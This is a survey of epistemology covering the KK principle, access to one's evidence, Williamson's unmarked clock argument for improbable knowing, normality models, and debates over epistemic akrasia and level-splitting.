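The argument against negative access does not depend on margins for error. In Salow's example in *Elusive Externalism*, someone knows that they are facing either a red wall or a white wall under red light. In the good case, they see that the wall is red, and their evidence includes the proposition that it is red. In the bad case, the wall is white and their evidence is only that it appears red, which Salow supposes makes it 0.9 probable that it is red. Their evidence in the bad case does not include the proposition that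 the wall is red, but they cannot tell that it doesn't, because their evidence leaves open that they are in the good case. Their estimate of how strongly their evidence supports the wall's being red is also higher than 0.9, and Salow's main concern is whether this makes epistemic akrasia rational.

Although Salow defends negative access elsewhere, here he argues that every externalist must accept some counterexamples of this kind. Externalists hold, roughly, that whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge can depend on facts one cannot discover by introspection and reflection. Nearly all our ways of gathering information occasionally deliver a falsehood without warning, and a falsehood cannot be evidence. One could protect negative access by denying that these sources ever provide evidence, but then we would have very little evidence. If they do provide evidence when they work,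 someone whose source has just failed will lack that evidence without being able to tell.

"Every externalist" is slightly too strong. Fratantonio and McGlynn, in *Reassessing the Case Against Evidential Externalism*, point out that a reliabilist, who thinks justification comes from reliable processes, may allow false propositions to be evidence, so "the wall is red" might be evidence in the bad case too. But Salow's argument needs only a small change to apply to this view, because a process can also become unreliable without warning.

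Internalists have an argument in the other direction, which Fratantonio and McGlynn take from Nicholas Silins. Gary perceives the world normally, while his twin Barry has the same beliefs and apparent experiences but is a brain in a vat. Suppose Gary's evidence includes facts about his surroundings, Barry's does not, and each can tell what his evidence includes. Barry could then notice that he lacks evidence he would have if he were not deceived, and infer that he is deceived. This seems impossible because, in Williamson's words, in the bad case "one cannot know how bad one's case is". But Barry's reasoning requires only negative access, which is knowledge of what his evidence lacks. An externalist can therefore avoid the argument by rejecting negative access and keeping positive access.

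Positive access causes a different problem for externalists. Suppose Gary reads 0.4 on an instrument and can tell from the armchair, without relying on any particular experience, that "the instrument reads 0.4" is part of his evidence. If he also knows from the armchair that evidence is always true, he can infer from the armchair what the instrument reads, which is absurd. Fratantonio and McGlynn reply that people sometimes have armchair knowledge of their evidence, but that this is plausible only because we think of easier examples. KK does not require armchair knowledge, so an externalist who accepts it can add that Gary knows what his evidence is partly because he has looked at the instrument.

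### "If I don't know it, it's true"

If people can know things without being in a position to know that they know them, they should sometimes be entitled to say "Padua is in Italy, but for all I know I don't know that it is". This sounds wrong. Dorst's *Abominable KK Failures* develops the point with conditionals, using the example of Kim, an unconfident examinee who can know that Padua is in Italy but cannot know that she can know it.

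Dorst makes two assumptions. The first, Diligence, is that if KK can fail at all, it can fail for someone who is certain of exactly what they are in a position to know. The second, Stability, is that anyone who is certain of p and leaves q open is certain that if q, then p. For example, if you are sure that it will rain and think it might be cold, you are sure that if it is cold, it will rain. Suppose that Kim is diligent, and that she is certain that Padua is in Italy but leaves open that she can't know it. By Stability, she is certain that if she can't know that Padua is in Italy, then it is in Italy. Since she is diligent, she can know this conditional.

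Jill offers Kim a bet that is off if Kim knows that Padua is in Italy. Otherwise, Kim wins one cent if Padua is in Italy and loses a dollar if it is not. If Kim may act on what she knows, she should accept, because she knows that she will win if the bet is on. Yet the bet is on only if she does not know that Padua is in Italy, and then it would be irrational to accept such unfavourable odds.

It also sounds bad for Kim to say "even if I don't know it, Padua is in Italy". She can properly say "even if Jim doesn't know it, Padua is in Italy", so the form of the sentence isn't the problem. Dorst compares Kim's first sentence with "Padua is in Italy, but I don't know that it is", which she cannot know, and suggests that she cannot know the conditional either.

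KK can explain why. If Kim knows the conditional, she also knows that Padua is in Italy, since this follows both if she knows it and if she doesn't. By KK, she then knows that she knows it, which rules out the "if" clause. People do know some conditionals whose "if" clause they have ruled out, such as "if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did". But Dorst argues that they know such a conditional only if they would still know it after losing just enough knowledge to leave the "if" clause open. In the Oswald case, they would still know that somebody shot Kennedy, whereas Kim would no longer know that Padua is in Italy.

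Someone who denies KK can reject one of Dorst's assumptions, or accept that Kim knows the conditional and find another reason why it sounds bad. In *Infelicitous Conditionals and KK*, Hawthorne and Isaacs (2023) argue that plausible heuristics explain the data, and that Dorst's tools predict poorly which sentences sound bad. The conditionals support KK only if KK best explains why they sound odd, so this rival explanation weakens the argument considerably.

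What people say can also count against KK. Hawthorne and Goldstein (2024), in *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, imagine Dudley, who says that he knows p but that he does not have 100 iterations of knowledge about it. If KK were true, Dudley would know that he has all 100, so he would not deny it. A defender can reply that Dudley is only in a position to know this. But that version of KK explains less about assertion. It allows someone to know that Padua is in Italy without actually knowing that they know it, and does not explain why they should not say this about themselves.

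### Knowledge as information

Externalists who accept KK need an account of knowledge on which it holds. Daniel Greco and Robert Stalnaker, following Fred Dretske, understand knowledge in terms of information. In Williamson's reconstruction, Magoo's visual state carries the information that the tree is between 656 and 676 inches tall if, necessarily, whenever he is in that state and conditions are normal, the tree's height is in that range. When conditions are in fact normal, he is in a position to know that the height is in that range. The argument for KK assumes that whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary. If so, the link between the state and the range holds in every possible case, so whenever Magoo is in that state under normal conditions, he is in a position to know that the height is in the range. His state therefore also carries the information that he knows this.

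On this account the known-margin premise is false. Suppose that the tree is 656 inches tall but puts Magoo in the same visual state, and that conditions are still just about normal. He would still know that it is not 655 inches tall, with no margin. Since, for all he knows, this is his situation, he does not know that if the tree is 656 inches tall, he does not know that it is not 655.

Williamson has two objections. The first is that what is normal can vary. When it had only recently become normal for women to vote, it was not yet normal for this to be normal. If the standard of normality varies between the possibilities that matter for knowledge, the step from "normally p" to "normally, normally p" fails, and so does the argument for KK. The second is that the account assumes people have perfect access to their own perceptual states. A state trivially carries the information that one is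 in it, but one's bodily state also carries exact information about one's blood pressure, which one still has to measure to know.

Williamson supports the second objection with a proof about a hand on an unmarked clock face. The proof concerns any similarity relation between directions that is transitive, treats all directions alike, and never links two directions without linking all closer pairs too. If such a relation links even two slightly different directions, it links each direction to its neighbours all the way round, and so by transitivity it links them all. The relation therefore links either all directions or no two different ones. According to Williamson, being in the same perceptual state is such a relation. If the observer's state is the same for every direction, they learn nothing by looking. If it is different for every direction, then on the information account they are in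 a position to know exactly which state they are in, however slight the differences. Defenders of KK can accept this precision about how things appear, but Williamson thinks that neither vision nor introspection is that precise.

Das and Salow's *Transparency and the KK Principle* defends KK with an account of self-knowledge on which we learn our attitude to a proposition by considering the proposition itself. Someone who knows that it is raining can move from "it is raining" to "I know that it is raining". The second belief is based on their knowledge that it is raining, and a belief with that basis cannot be false. So even a reliabilist can count the second belief as knowledge.

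Williamson replies that having the same basis is also transitive, so in the clock case it groups beliefs either too coarsely or too finely to be useful. If beliefs only have to be reliable across cases with similar bases, then one may know that it is raining without knowing it in all the similar cases, and the guarantee no longer holds. The objection has some force, because Das and Salow sometimes speak of similar bases when explaining why bases matter. It is less decisive against someone who thinks that knowing is itself a distinctive basis, but then much of the argument for KK depends on that claim.

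### Normality models

Goodman and Salow (2021), in *Knowledge from Probability*, describe a framework that can accommodate either side. They treat a person's evidence as part of what the person knows, rather than all of it, and in their main models evidence satisfies both access principles. The question is whether KK holds for knowledge that goes beyond the evidence. They rank the possibilities compatible with the evidence by how normal they are, and derive the ranking from probabilities. A person believes that things are not sufficiently less normal than they might have been. There are then two definitions of knowledge:

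- On Stalnaker's definition, one cannot rule out any possibility that is compatible with one's beliefs or at least as normal as the actual situation.
- On Williamson's definition, one also cannot rule out possibilities that are less normal than the actual situation but not sufficiently less normal.

In one of their cases, someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. Longer runs of tails are less normal than shorter ones. With a threshold of 0.99, one outcome is sufficiently less normal than another if it takes at least seven more flips, because the flipping is then less than a hundredth as likely to last that long. Before the first flip, an observer who knows the set-up believes that heads will come within seven flips. The table shows what the observer knows, depending on when heads actually comes.

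| Heads first comes on flip | Stalnaker: one knows it will come by flip | Williamson: one knows it will come by flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 |

Suppose heads will come on the first flip. On both definitions, the observer knows that it will come by flip 7. But for all they know, it will come on flip 2, and on Williamson's definition they would then know only that it will come by flip 8. So they do not know that they know it will come by flip 7, and KK fails. On Stalnaker's definition, they would still know that it will come by flip 7 if it came on flip 2, and KK holds throughout.

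Negative access to one's knowledge fails even on Stalnaker's definition. Suppose heads will not come until flip 10, but the observer believes it will come by flip 7. The belief is false, so they do not know that heads will come by flip 7. But they cannot tell that they do not know this, because for all they know heads will come on the first flip, in which case they do know it. The person facing the white wall is in the same position.

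De Florio and Fano (2020) argue in *Williamson On the Margins of Knowledge* that the case against KK fails in science, where researchers quantify their measurement error. In Goodman and Salow's model of a scale with normally distributed errors, one believes that the true value lies within two standard deviations of the reading. If the scale is off by one standard deviation, one knows on Stalnaker's definition that the true value is within two standard deviations of the reading, but on Williamson's only that it is within about 2.45. The error is fully quantified under both definitions, so quantifying it does not settle whether KK holds.

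The coin example shows a problem with each definition. If heads will come on flip 7, then on Stalnaker's definition the observer knows at the start that it will come by then. Yet after six tails there will be an even chance that it does not. *Taking a chance on KK*, by Goodman and Salow, draws an argument against KK from another case about knowledge and objective chance, and examines how KK's defenders might respond. On Williamson's definition, anything the observer knows at the start about when heads will come has at most a 1 in 128 chance of being false at any point before the coin lands heads. But then the observer's belief that heads will come within seven flips, which has a probability of 127/128, is knowledge only if heads comes on the first flip, so half the time it is not knowledge.

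## The unmarked clock and improbable knowing

In the examples so far, when someone knows something without being in a position to know that they know it, there is still a fair chance, on their evidence, that they know it. The chance is 1/2 for the observer of the short rod and 11/21 for the woman in case 490 of the cold morning. Williamson argues that it can be as close to zero as one likes. He uses the term "improbable knowing" for cases in which someone knows something although it is very improbable, on their own evidence, that they know it.

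The definitions alone allow for improbable knowing. Suppose the rod model had one world in which the rod is short, 99 in which it is medium and one in which it is long. When the rod is short, the observer knows that it is not long. But 100 worlds are then compatible with what the observer knows, and in only one of them does the observer know that the rod is not long, so the probability that they know it is 1/100. But nothing about rods supports counting the worlds this way. An older example is the examinee who gives correct answers about English history but takes them for guesses, because he has forgotten that he ever had lessons. It may be extremely improbable on his evidence that he knows the answers, but an internalist can deny that he knows them. Williamson wanted a case that does not depend on such a disputed judgment, and he found one in the ordinary limits of eyesight.

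### An interval one knows only at its midpoint

Someone looks from a distance at a round dial with a single hand and no markings. The hand can point at any of n evenly spaced positions, and neighbouring positions are too close for the observer to tell apart. Worlds differ only in where the hand points, and the distance between two positions is the fewest steps around the dial from one to the other. Williamson assumes that whether the observer can tell two positions apart depends only on this distance. Real people may tell positions apart more easily near the vertical and the horizontal, but he thinks this does not matter.

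The epistemically possible positions are then those at most h steps from the true one, where the number h is the margin for error. The observer's eyesight is imperfect, so h is at least 1. The observer still learns something by looking at the dial, so 2h + 1 is less than n. R(w), the strongest proposition the observer knows at w, is therefore an interval of 2h + 1 positions centered on the true one.

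The observer knows R(w) only at w. Suppose they know it at some world x. Since R(x) is the strongest thing they know at x, R(x) ⊆ R(w). But both intervals have 2h + 1 members, so they are the same interval and have the same midpoint, which means that x = w. Hence only one of the 2h + 1 equally weighted worlds in R(w) is a world where the observer knows R(w), and

Prob_w(KR(w)) = 1/(2h + 1).

With sixty positions, a margin of 5 and the hand at 20, the observer knows that the hand is between 15 and 25. If it were at 21, they would know only that it is between 16 and 26. They would also not know that it is between 15 and 25 if it were at any of the other nine possible positions, so the probability that they know this is 1/11. If the same dial had 600 positions and the observer had the same eyesight, the margin would be 50 steps and the probability 1/101.

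Only knowledge near the limit of what the observer can see is this improbable. On the dial with sixty positions, the observer also knows that the hand is between 13 and 27, and the probability that they know this is 5/11. They also know that it is between 10 and 30, and the probability that they know this is 1, because they would know it at all eleven possible positions. The observer must also be able to express the propositions in sentences such as "the hand is between 3.55 and 4.05". Otherwise they could claim exact knowledge by saying that the hand is where it is.

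The observer may even know that their knowledge is improbable. At any world, the probability that they know that the hand is between 15 and 25 is 1/11 if position 20 is compatible with what they know there, and 0 otherwise. So this probability is at most 1/11 in every world of the model. The observer knows whatever is true in every world, knows that they know it, and so on without end. At position 20, they therefore know that the hand is between 15 and 25, and also know that the probability that they know this is at most 1/11.

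A stricter standard for knowledge lowers the probability rather than raising it, because it widens the margin. With a margin of 10, the probability is 1/21. It keeps falling as the standard gets stricter, until the observer learns nothing from looking.

Denying that one's evidence is what one knows does not help much either. If evidence has its own margin of h* steps, the observer still knows R(w) only at w, and the probability that they know it is 1/(2h* + 1). The argument also works for rational belief, even though rational beliefs can be false. If the observer rightly takes themselves to be free of illusions, so that only their limited eyesight matters, then by the same symmetry rational belief has a fixed margin too. It can therefore be rational to believe something even when it is almost certain on one's evidence that believing it is not rational.

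This result still holds if rational belief requires truth in most of the possible worlds rather than all of them. Suppose it is rational to believe whatever is true at eight or more of the eleven possible positions. Take a proposition that is true at exactly eight of the positions from 15 to 25, including 15 and 25 themselves, and nowhere else. If the hand is anywhere but 20, at least one of those two end positions is not possible, so the proposition is true at seven possible positions at most, which means it is rational to believe only when the hand is exactly at 20.

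### Why symmetry rules out transitivity

The clock gives a shorter argument against positive access than Magoo's tree does. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, starts from two assumptions. The first is that the strongest thing the observer learns is that the hand lies in some interval from a to b, inclusive. The second is that the observer's evidence includes the proposition that if the hand is at b, their evidence does not include the proposition that it is not past b. By the first assumption, their evidence does include the proposition that the hand is not past b, so by positive access it also includes the fact that it does. Together with the second assumption, this rules out the hand's being at b, which contradicts the first. Gallow rejects neither assumption, but notes that Salow and Stalnaker keep positive access by rejecting the second.

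Williamson thinks the symmetry of the dial leaves little room for that. If epistemic possibility were transitive and the observer could not rule out one small step, they could not rule out any position, because small steps add up, as in his proof about similarity relations on a clock face.

This reasoning does not require the worlds to differ only in the position of the hand. They may also differ in how good the observer's eyesight is, or in any other respect, as long as four conditions hold:

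- Turning the hand through the same angle in every world leaves the pattern of epistemic possibility unchanged.
- If the observer cannot rule out a larger turn, they cannot rule out a smaller one.
- In at least one realistic world the observer can rule out some position.
- In that same world there is some small turn that they cannot rule out.

The first condition allows an observer who sees better near twelve and six o'clock. It only requires another world where the hand and the bias are both rotated by 90 degrees, so that the observer sees better near three and nine. Williamson also proves that these conditions add no new general principles of epistemic logic, since a clock can be attached to any model of knowledge. Defenders of KK who rely on the information account can still deny the last condition.

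### A margin of unknown width

In the simple model, the observer never knows exactly what they know, but always knows how much they know, which is an interval of 2h + 1 positions. This is unrealistic, because people are usually unsure how good their eyesight is. It also affects the result, because an observer with a slightly narrower margin could know the same interval from more than one position.

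Let H be the strongest thing the observer actually knows about the hand, and consider what their margin might be. If it is wider than it actually is, they do not know H, because a wider interval does not fit inside a narrower one. If it is the same, the earlier reasoning applies and the probability that they know H is below 1/2. If it is narrower, the probability is at most 1. Now suppose that the margin is as likely to be wider as narrower, with probability q for each. The probability that the observer knows H is then at most

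q + (1 − 2q)/2 = 1/2.

So they know H, although the probability that they know it is at most 1/2. It is often much lower. Suppose that the margin is equally likely to be 4, 5 or 6, whatever the position, and that the hand is at 20 with an actual margin of 5. The observer would know that the hand is between 15 and 25 from three of the eleven positions in that range if the margin were 4, from one if it were 5, and from none if it were 6. The probability that they know it is therefore 4/33, about 12 per cent.

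### Real and apparent positions

Another of Williamson's refinements distinguishes the hand's real position from its apparent position. As a concession to his opponents, he supposes that the observer knows the apparent position exactly. The observer's beliefs about the hand depend only on its apparent position, and they believe that it is within h steps of there. Their knowledge also depends on how accurate the appearance is. If the apparent position is d steps from the real one, they know only that the hand is within h + d steps of the apparent position. Without some such widening, a large enough error would lead the observer to "know" something false.

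The table describes an observer with h = 5 to whom the hand appears to be at 20. The last column follows from Williamson's rule, because under that rule the observer would know the same interval, or a narrower one, wherever the error was no greater than it actually is.

| Real position | What the observer believes | What the observer knows | Probability that they know this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 | 1/11 |
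| 23 | 15 to 25 | 12 to 28 | 7/17 |
| 28 | 15 to 25 | 7 to 33 | 17/27 |

Knowledge is still very improbable when the appearance is accurate, and becomes less improbable as the appearance gets less accurate. In the first row, the observer believes that the hand is between 15 and 25 but does not believe that they know it. They know that they have the first belief and lack the second. Williamson regards this as modesty rather than irrationality, because they know everything they believe.

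The second row is a Gettier case, a justified true belief that is not knowledge. The observer correctly believes that the hand is between 15 and 25, and would know it if the hand were where it appears to be. Since none of the observer's beliefs is false, the case is more like seeing a real barn among fakes than like Edmund Gettier's own examples. Williamson did not design the model to produce Gettier cases, and he takes their emergence as some confirmation of the model.

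In the third row the belief is false, and the observer is in the same situation as someone facing the white wall under red light. For all they know, the hand is at 20, but if it were, they would know that it is not at 28. So negative access fails here as well as positive access.

### Objections to the model

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman objected that an earlier version of the argument never states the proposition that the observer supposedly knows. They took it to be something like "it is pointing somewhere in there", where "there" refers to the exact limits of the observer's discrimination. Williamson answers that the observer can state an ordinary interval, such as 3.55 to 4.05. Conee and Feldman also assumed that positions the observer cannot tell apart must look the same, and he replies that they may look different in ways the observer cannot detect. Their own examples of improbable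 knowing depend on the principle that knowing something requires believing it. The clock example does not, because its observer may be certain that they believe the hand is between 15 and 25 and still have good evidence that they do not know it.

*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* makes a more serious charge, that the example confuses two kinds of error. An estimate has random error if the truth can vary while the estimate stays the same, and systematic error if the truth differs from the estimate on average. Suppose the hand is at 23, the observer's best guess is 21, and such guesses are never more than two steps out. If looking is treated as a kind of measurement, the observer knows that the hand is between 19 and 23, an interval around the guess. In Williamson's simple model with a margin of 2, they instead know that it is between 21 and 25, an interval around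 the truth. That model therefore fits only an observer whose guesses are always right but who does not realise it. Such an observer also makes a systematic error. With a margin of 5 and the hand at 20, they are 10/11 confident that it is somewhere else, even though they have exactly this evidence only when it is at 20. The paper holds that ideal reasoners make only random errors.

The point about measurement is a fair objection to the simple model, but not to the model with apparent positions. The paper sets that model aside because its main targets are two other philosophers' uses of the clock. The point about systematic error assumes that rational confidence must match how often a claim is true among cases with exactly the same evidence. If that were right, the observer should be certain that the hand is at 20 even though they cannot tell 20 from 21. Williamson can reasonably deny this,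 but he must then accept that rational confidence can be wrong on average for a given body of evidence.

The objection is stronger if the observer knows exactly where the hand appears to be and the appearance is never off by more than two steps. If the hand appears to be at 21, the possible positions are 19 to 23 wherever it really is, so both access principles hold and improbable knowing disappears. This seems right for an instrument with guaranteed accuracy, but eyesight has no such guarantee, and Williamson doubts that introspection is so exact. Counting only the appearance as evidence doesn't help either. If any real position is compatible with a given appearance, and all sixty have equal weight, the probability that the observer knows that the hand is between 15 and 25 falls from 1/11 to 1/60. Giving more weight to small errors raises it only to the probability that the appearance is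 exactly right.

Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019), in *Inexact knowledge 2.0*, object that in the simple model people know too little about their own ignorance. If the hand seems to be around 20, one can surely know that one can rule out neither 19 nor 20. In the model this is impossible. If the margin is 5 and the hand is at 20, then for all the observer knows it is at 25, where they would rule out 19. So they do not know that they cannot rule out 19. Similar reasoning applies to every position except 20, so there is at most one position that the observer can know they have not ruled out. Making the observer unsure of the margin does not help, because it only adds possibilities.

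Their remedy is an interval that widens as the hand gets further from some best position. If the hand looks to be around 20, one may think that one's eyesight is not very good if the hand is really at 30. Some of these models have the same structure as Williamson's model with apparent positions. In the table above, positions 15 to 25 remain open in every row, so the observer knows they have not ruled out any of them.

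The approach also works in non-perceptual cases, such as guessing the total price of the goods in a shopping cart. If a few expensive items are hidden from view, the shopper knows less about the maximum price but no less about the minimum, so the interval may widen on one side only. KK fails in these models too. When the hand is at the best position, the observer's knowledge of the full interval remains as improbable as before, even if the interval widens on only one side. So the objection is a good reason to abandon the fixed margin, but not improbable knowing.

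Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases and Epistemic Logic*, dispute the conclusions Williamson draws from Gettier cases. They argue that people in such cases are rationally justified and not merely excused, because a false belief based on misleading evidence is not a failure of rationality. They also argue that stronger logics than Williamson's, including some in which KK holds, yield Gettier cases without some uncomfortable consequences of his models.

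Suppose again that the hand appears to be at 20 and that the observer believes it is between 15 and 25. On Stalnaker's definition of knowledge, as Goodman and Salow state it, the observer can rule out only positions that are outside this range and farther from 20 than the real one. If the hand is between 15 and 25, they therefore know that it is. They would also know this at every position they have left open, so the probability that they know it is 1. Their knowledge is inexact but not improbable, a combination that Jeremy Goodman defends in *Inexact Knowledge Without Improbable Knowing* (2013).

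Gettier cases still occur. If the hand is at 28, the observer believes that it is between 15 and 25, and so also believes that it is either between 15 and 25 or at 28. This second belief is true, but it is not knowledge, because the observer has not ruled out 27. As in Gettier's own examples, the observer has inferred a truth from a falsehood. So producing Gettier cases does not by itself favour Williamson's model over one in which KK holds. His model differs in also producing Gettier cases without any false belief, like the one in the second row of the table.

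The drawback, as with the tree, is that it allows knowledge without a margin. If the hand is at 25 but appears to be at 20, the observer knows that it is not at 26. Someone who accepts this has no reason to believe in improbable knowing, but anyone who thinks that knowledge requires a margin cannot say that KK fails only slightly.

### High probability and justified belief

If there is improbable knowing, high probability is not enough for justified belief. On the dial with 600 positions, let p be the strongest thing the observer knows about the hand. The probability of p is 1, and the probability that they do not know p is 100/101, so the conjunction "p and I do not know p" is about 99 per cent probable on their evidence. On a threshold view of justification, one has justification to believe anything whose probability exceeds some fixed number below 1. If the positions are fine enough, the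 probability of the conjunction exceeds any such threshold. Yet it seems that nobody can have justification to believe "it is raining and I do not know that it is raining". Lotteries raise a similar problem with "my ticket will lose and I do not know that it will", but only on the assumption that one cannot know that a ticket will lose, which the clock example does not require.

Williamson also uses improbable knowing to defend the principle that one knows whatever one competently deduces from several things one knows. Suppose a historian has carefully checked 500 independent claims, all of them true, and believes their conjunction. It seems too sceptical to deny that she knows each claim, but her past rate of error makes it almost certain that at least one of them is false. Many people conclude that she knows each claim but not the conjunction.

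Williamson's model gives each of the historian's claims its own scale from 0 to 2k. A claim is true if its value is above 0, and with a margin of k she knows it if its value is above k. Suppose every claim has the value 2k. For all she knows, the value of a given claim could be any whole number from k to 2k, and she knows the claim at all of these k + 1 values except k itself. With k = 99, the probability that she knows a given claim is 99 per cent. The claims are independent, so the probability that she knows all 500 is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. Yet she does know all of them, and their conjunction too. On Williamson's diagnosis, we withhold the word "knows" when it is very improbable that someone knows, but not when it is 99 per cent probable. The model assumes the principle about deduction, so it cannot establish it, but it does show that we should expect our reaction to the historian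 even if the principle is true.

### The four-position dial

A dial with four positions is enough to show how misleading this kind of evidence can be. The positions are numbered 1 to 4 clockwise, and the observer sees the hand just well enough to rule out the position opposite it. This is the simple model with n = 4 and h = 1. The four positions have equal prior weight, and the claim in question is that the hand is at an odd position.

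| Real position | Epistemically possible positions | Is the claim true? | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, 2 | yes | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | no | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | yes | 1/3 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 1 | no | 2/3 |

The claim has a probability of 2/3 whenever it is false and 1/3 whenever it is true. An observer who could tell what their evidence was would know where the hand was, since each body of evidence corresponds to a single position. But the four bodies of evidence overlap, and none contains another. Gallow points out that positive access must fail when someone may receive either of two bodies of evidence related in this way.

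The misleading pattern depends partly on the choice of claim. On the dial with sixty positions and a margin of 5, the probability that the hand is at an odd position is 6/11 when it is even and 5/11 when it is odd, so the effect is the same but weaker. With a margin of 4, the effect reverses and the evidence favours the truth. The small dial also has the faults of the simple model. The true position is the only one the observer knows they have not ruled out, and an observer who follows the evidence is wrong about the claim more often than not.

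The observer's uncertainty about what their evidence supports is also misleading. Suppose the hand is at 1, so that it could be at 4, 1 or 2, given the observer's evidence. The claim that it is at an odd position then has a probability of 1/3. If the hand were at 4 or 2, the claim would have a probability of 2/3. So it is 2/3 probable on the observer's evidence that the claim is 2/3 probable, when its actual probability is 1/3.

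## Epistemic akrasia and level-splitting

Suppose the hand on the four-position dial is at 4, and the observer matches their confidence to their evidence. They are then 2/3 confident that the hand is at an odd position, and also 2/3 confident that their evidence supports this claim only to degree 1/3. Philosophers call this mismatch epistemic akrasia, by analogy with practical akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgement about what to do. In the simplest case, someone outright believes "it is raining, but my evidence doesn't support that". Most people find such a combination irrational, and the claim that rationality forbids it is called the enkratic requirement.

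### Measuring the mismatch

For degrees of confidence, Salow counts someone as akratic if their confidence in a claim differs from their best estimate of how strongly their evidence supports it. The best estimate is the expected support, an average of the possible degrees of support weighted by their probability:

Expected support for q at w = the sum, over all worlds x in R(w), of Prob_w(x) × Prob_x(q).

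When the hand is at 4, the possible positions are 3, 4 and 1. The support for "odd" at these positions is 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3 respectively. The expected support is therefore (1/3 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 4/9, while the actual support is 2/3.

In the bad case of the red wall, where the wall is white under red light, the evidence gives 0.9 support to the claim that the wall is red. If the wall were red, the support would be 1. The expected support is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.99. More generally, if the actual support is x, the expected support is 2x − x², which differs from x unless x is 0 or 1.

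Uncertainty about one's evidence doesn't produce a mismatch for every claim. Suppose someone's evidence makes a claim 1/2 probable, and gives probability 1/3 each to their having this evidence, evidence that refutes the claim, and evidence that proves it. The claim's expected support is then (1/2 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/2, the same as its probability. But the mismatch reappears for a second claim, that they have the evidence that proves the first. This claim has probability 1/3, but its expected support is (1/3 + 0 + 1)/3 = 4/9, assuming that someone with either of the conclusive bodies of evidence could tell which one they had.

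Salow reports that Williamson, Dov Samet and Dorst have proved that some mismatch is unavoidable once negative access fails. The proof is short for finite models where every world has some prior weight. Suppose that actual and expected support are equal for every claim at every world.

- At any world w, the proposition R(w) has probability 1, so its expected support must be 1 too. It must then have probability 1 at every world x in R(w), which means that R(x) ⊆ R(w). This is positive access.
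- Now suppose that negative access fails at w, so that for some x in R(w), R(w) is not included in R(x). Then w is not in R(x), because positive access would otherwise make R(w) ⊆ R(x). Let q be R(x). By positive access, q has probability 1 at every world in q, so these worlds alone contribute Prob_w(q) to the expected support for q at w. But w contributes something as well, since it lies outside q and gives q a probability above 0. The expected support is therefore greater than the actual support, which contradicts the assumption.

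So an enkratic requirement that covers every degree of confidence is compatible with following one's evidence only if both access principles hold.

Salow shows that failures of negative access can cause mismatches as large as one likes, not only small ones like the 0.09 in the red wall case. Suppose a creature has 10,000 independent ways of learning facts. In one world all of them fail, in 10,000 worlds exactly one fails, and in 100 worlds they all work. Whenever one works, it rules out the worlds where it fails. Let p be the claim that all 10,000 work. Where exactly one fails, the creature can rule out everything except its own world and the 100 good ones, so p is 100/101 probable. Where all of them fail, it can rule out nothing, so p is only 100/10,101 probable, or about 1 per cent. Yet its evidence there also makes it about 99 per cent probable that p is about 99 per cent probable. Positive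 access holds throughout this model.

### The sleepy detective

Horowitz (2014), in *Evidence as a guide to truth*, argues that akrasia licenses bad reasoning and irrational action. In her main example, a detective called Sam works late into the night and reasons correctly from codes, photographs and letters to the conclusion that Lucy is the thief. His partner Alex then tells him that when he works this late, he is usually wrong about what his evidence supports.

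Level-splitters think that Sam's evidence can support both the claim that Lucy is the thief and the claim that his evidence does not support her guilt, and that he can rationally believe both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Higher-Order Evidence* lists Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Allen Coates, Brian Weatherson and Williamson among them. Their view allows each part of the evidence to count where it is relevant, since Alex's remark is about Sam, not Lucy. A stronger argument for the view is that if the codes and letters entail that Lucy is guilty, they still entail it after Sam adds Alex's remark to his evidence, and it is surely rational to believe what one's evidence entails.

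Lasonen-Aarnio argues against adding an exception to the rule "believe what your evidence entails" for people with reason to doubt their reasoning. The same doubts can arise about the rule with the exception built in. Ranking the rules requires a further rule, which is also open to doubt. Declaring some final rule immune to doubt would stop the regress, but it would then be unclear why the original rule was not immune.

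Sam's two beliefs cause trouble when he acts on them. Together they amount to "Lucy is the thief, but it is irrational for me to believe that she is". Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, compares this with "it is raining but I don't believe it", which nearly everyone regards as irrational to believe. A level-splitter can reply that it may be rational to believe each of two things but not their conjunction. This reply does not help much with degrees of confidence. If Sam is 90 per cent confident that Lucy is guilty and 90 per cent confident that his evidence does not support this, then by the laws of probability he must be at least 80 per cent confident of both together. He should therefore bet at odds of 4 to 1 that she is guilty and that his evidence does not support this, although that evidence is all he has to go on.

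Whiting has a similar example about action. A detective believes that a butler is innocent, and also that this belief is irrational. He decides to let the butler go because of the first belief, and he advises his colleagues to stop him because of the second.

Horowitz's objection about inference is more damaging. Suppose Sam reaches a verdict late at night on ten cases in a row, each time with a warning like Alex's. If he may keep believing each verdict, he may count each one as a success and conclude that he has an excellent record and that the warnings were wrong. This reasoning is absurd, because he has checked his verdicts only against themselves.

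Level-splitters can agree that something is wrong with Sam. Whiting reads Lasonen-Aarnio and Williamson as saying that each of Sam's beliefs is rational but that a separate standard condemns the combination. He notes that this brings them close to philosophers who think that "rational" has two meanings, one about following the evidence and one about coherence. That position is reasonable, but it concedes much of what the enkratic requirement was meant to capture. On the opposing side, *Epistemic Akrasia and Treacherous Propositions* argues that the connection between epistemic standing and truth explains why akrasia is an epistemic fault, and that odd actions and assertions do not.

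### The dartboard

Horowitz contrasts Sam with someone looking at a dartboard. A dart can land only on the points of a grid, and the observer can tell where it is to within one step up, down, left or right. The dart lands near the middle, and the observer's evidence leaves open the true point and its four neighbours, all equally probable. The claim that the dart is on one of those four neighbours therefore has probability 4/5. But if the dart were on any of the four, the evidence would leave open a different set of five points, which would include only that one of the four, so the support for the claim would be 1/5. The expected support is 1/5 × 4/5 + 4/5 × 1/5 = 0.32.

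According to Horowitz, this mismatch is harmless because the evidence supports this particular claim strongly when the claim is false and weakly when it is true. Detectives, by contrast, expect their evidence to point towards the culprit.

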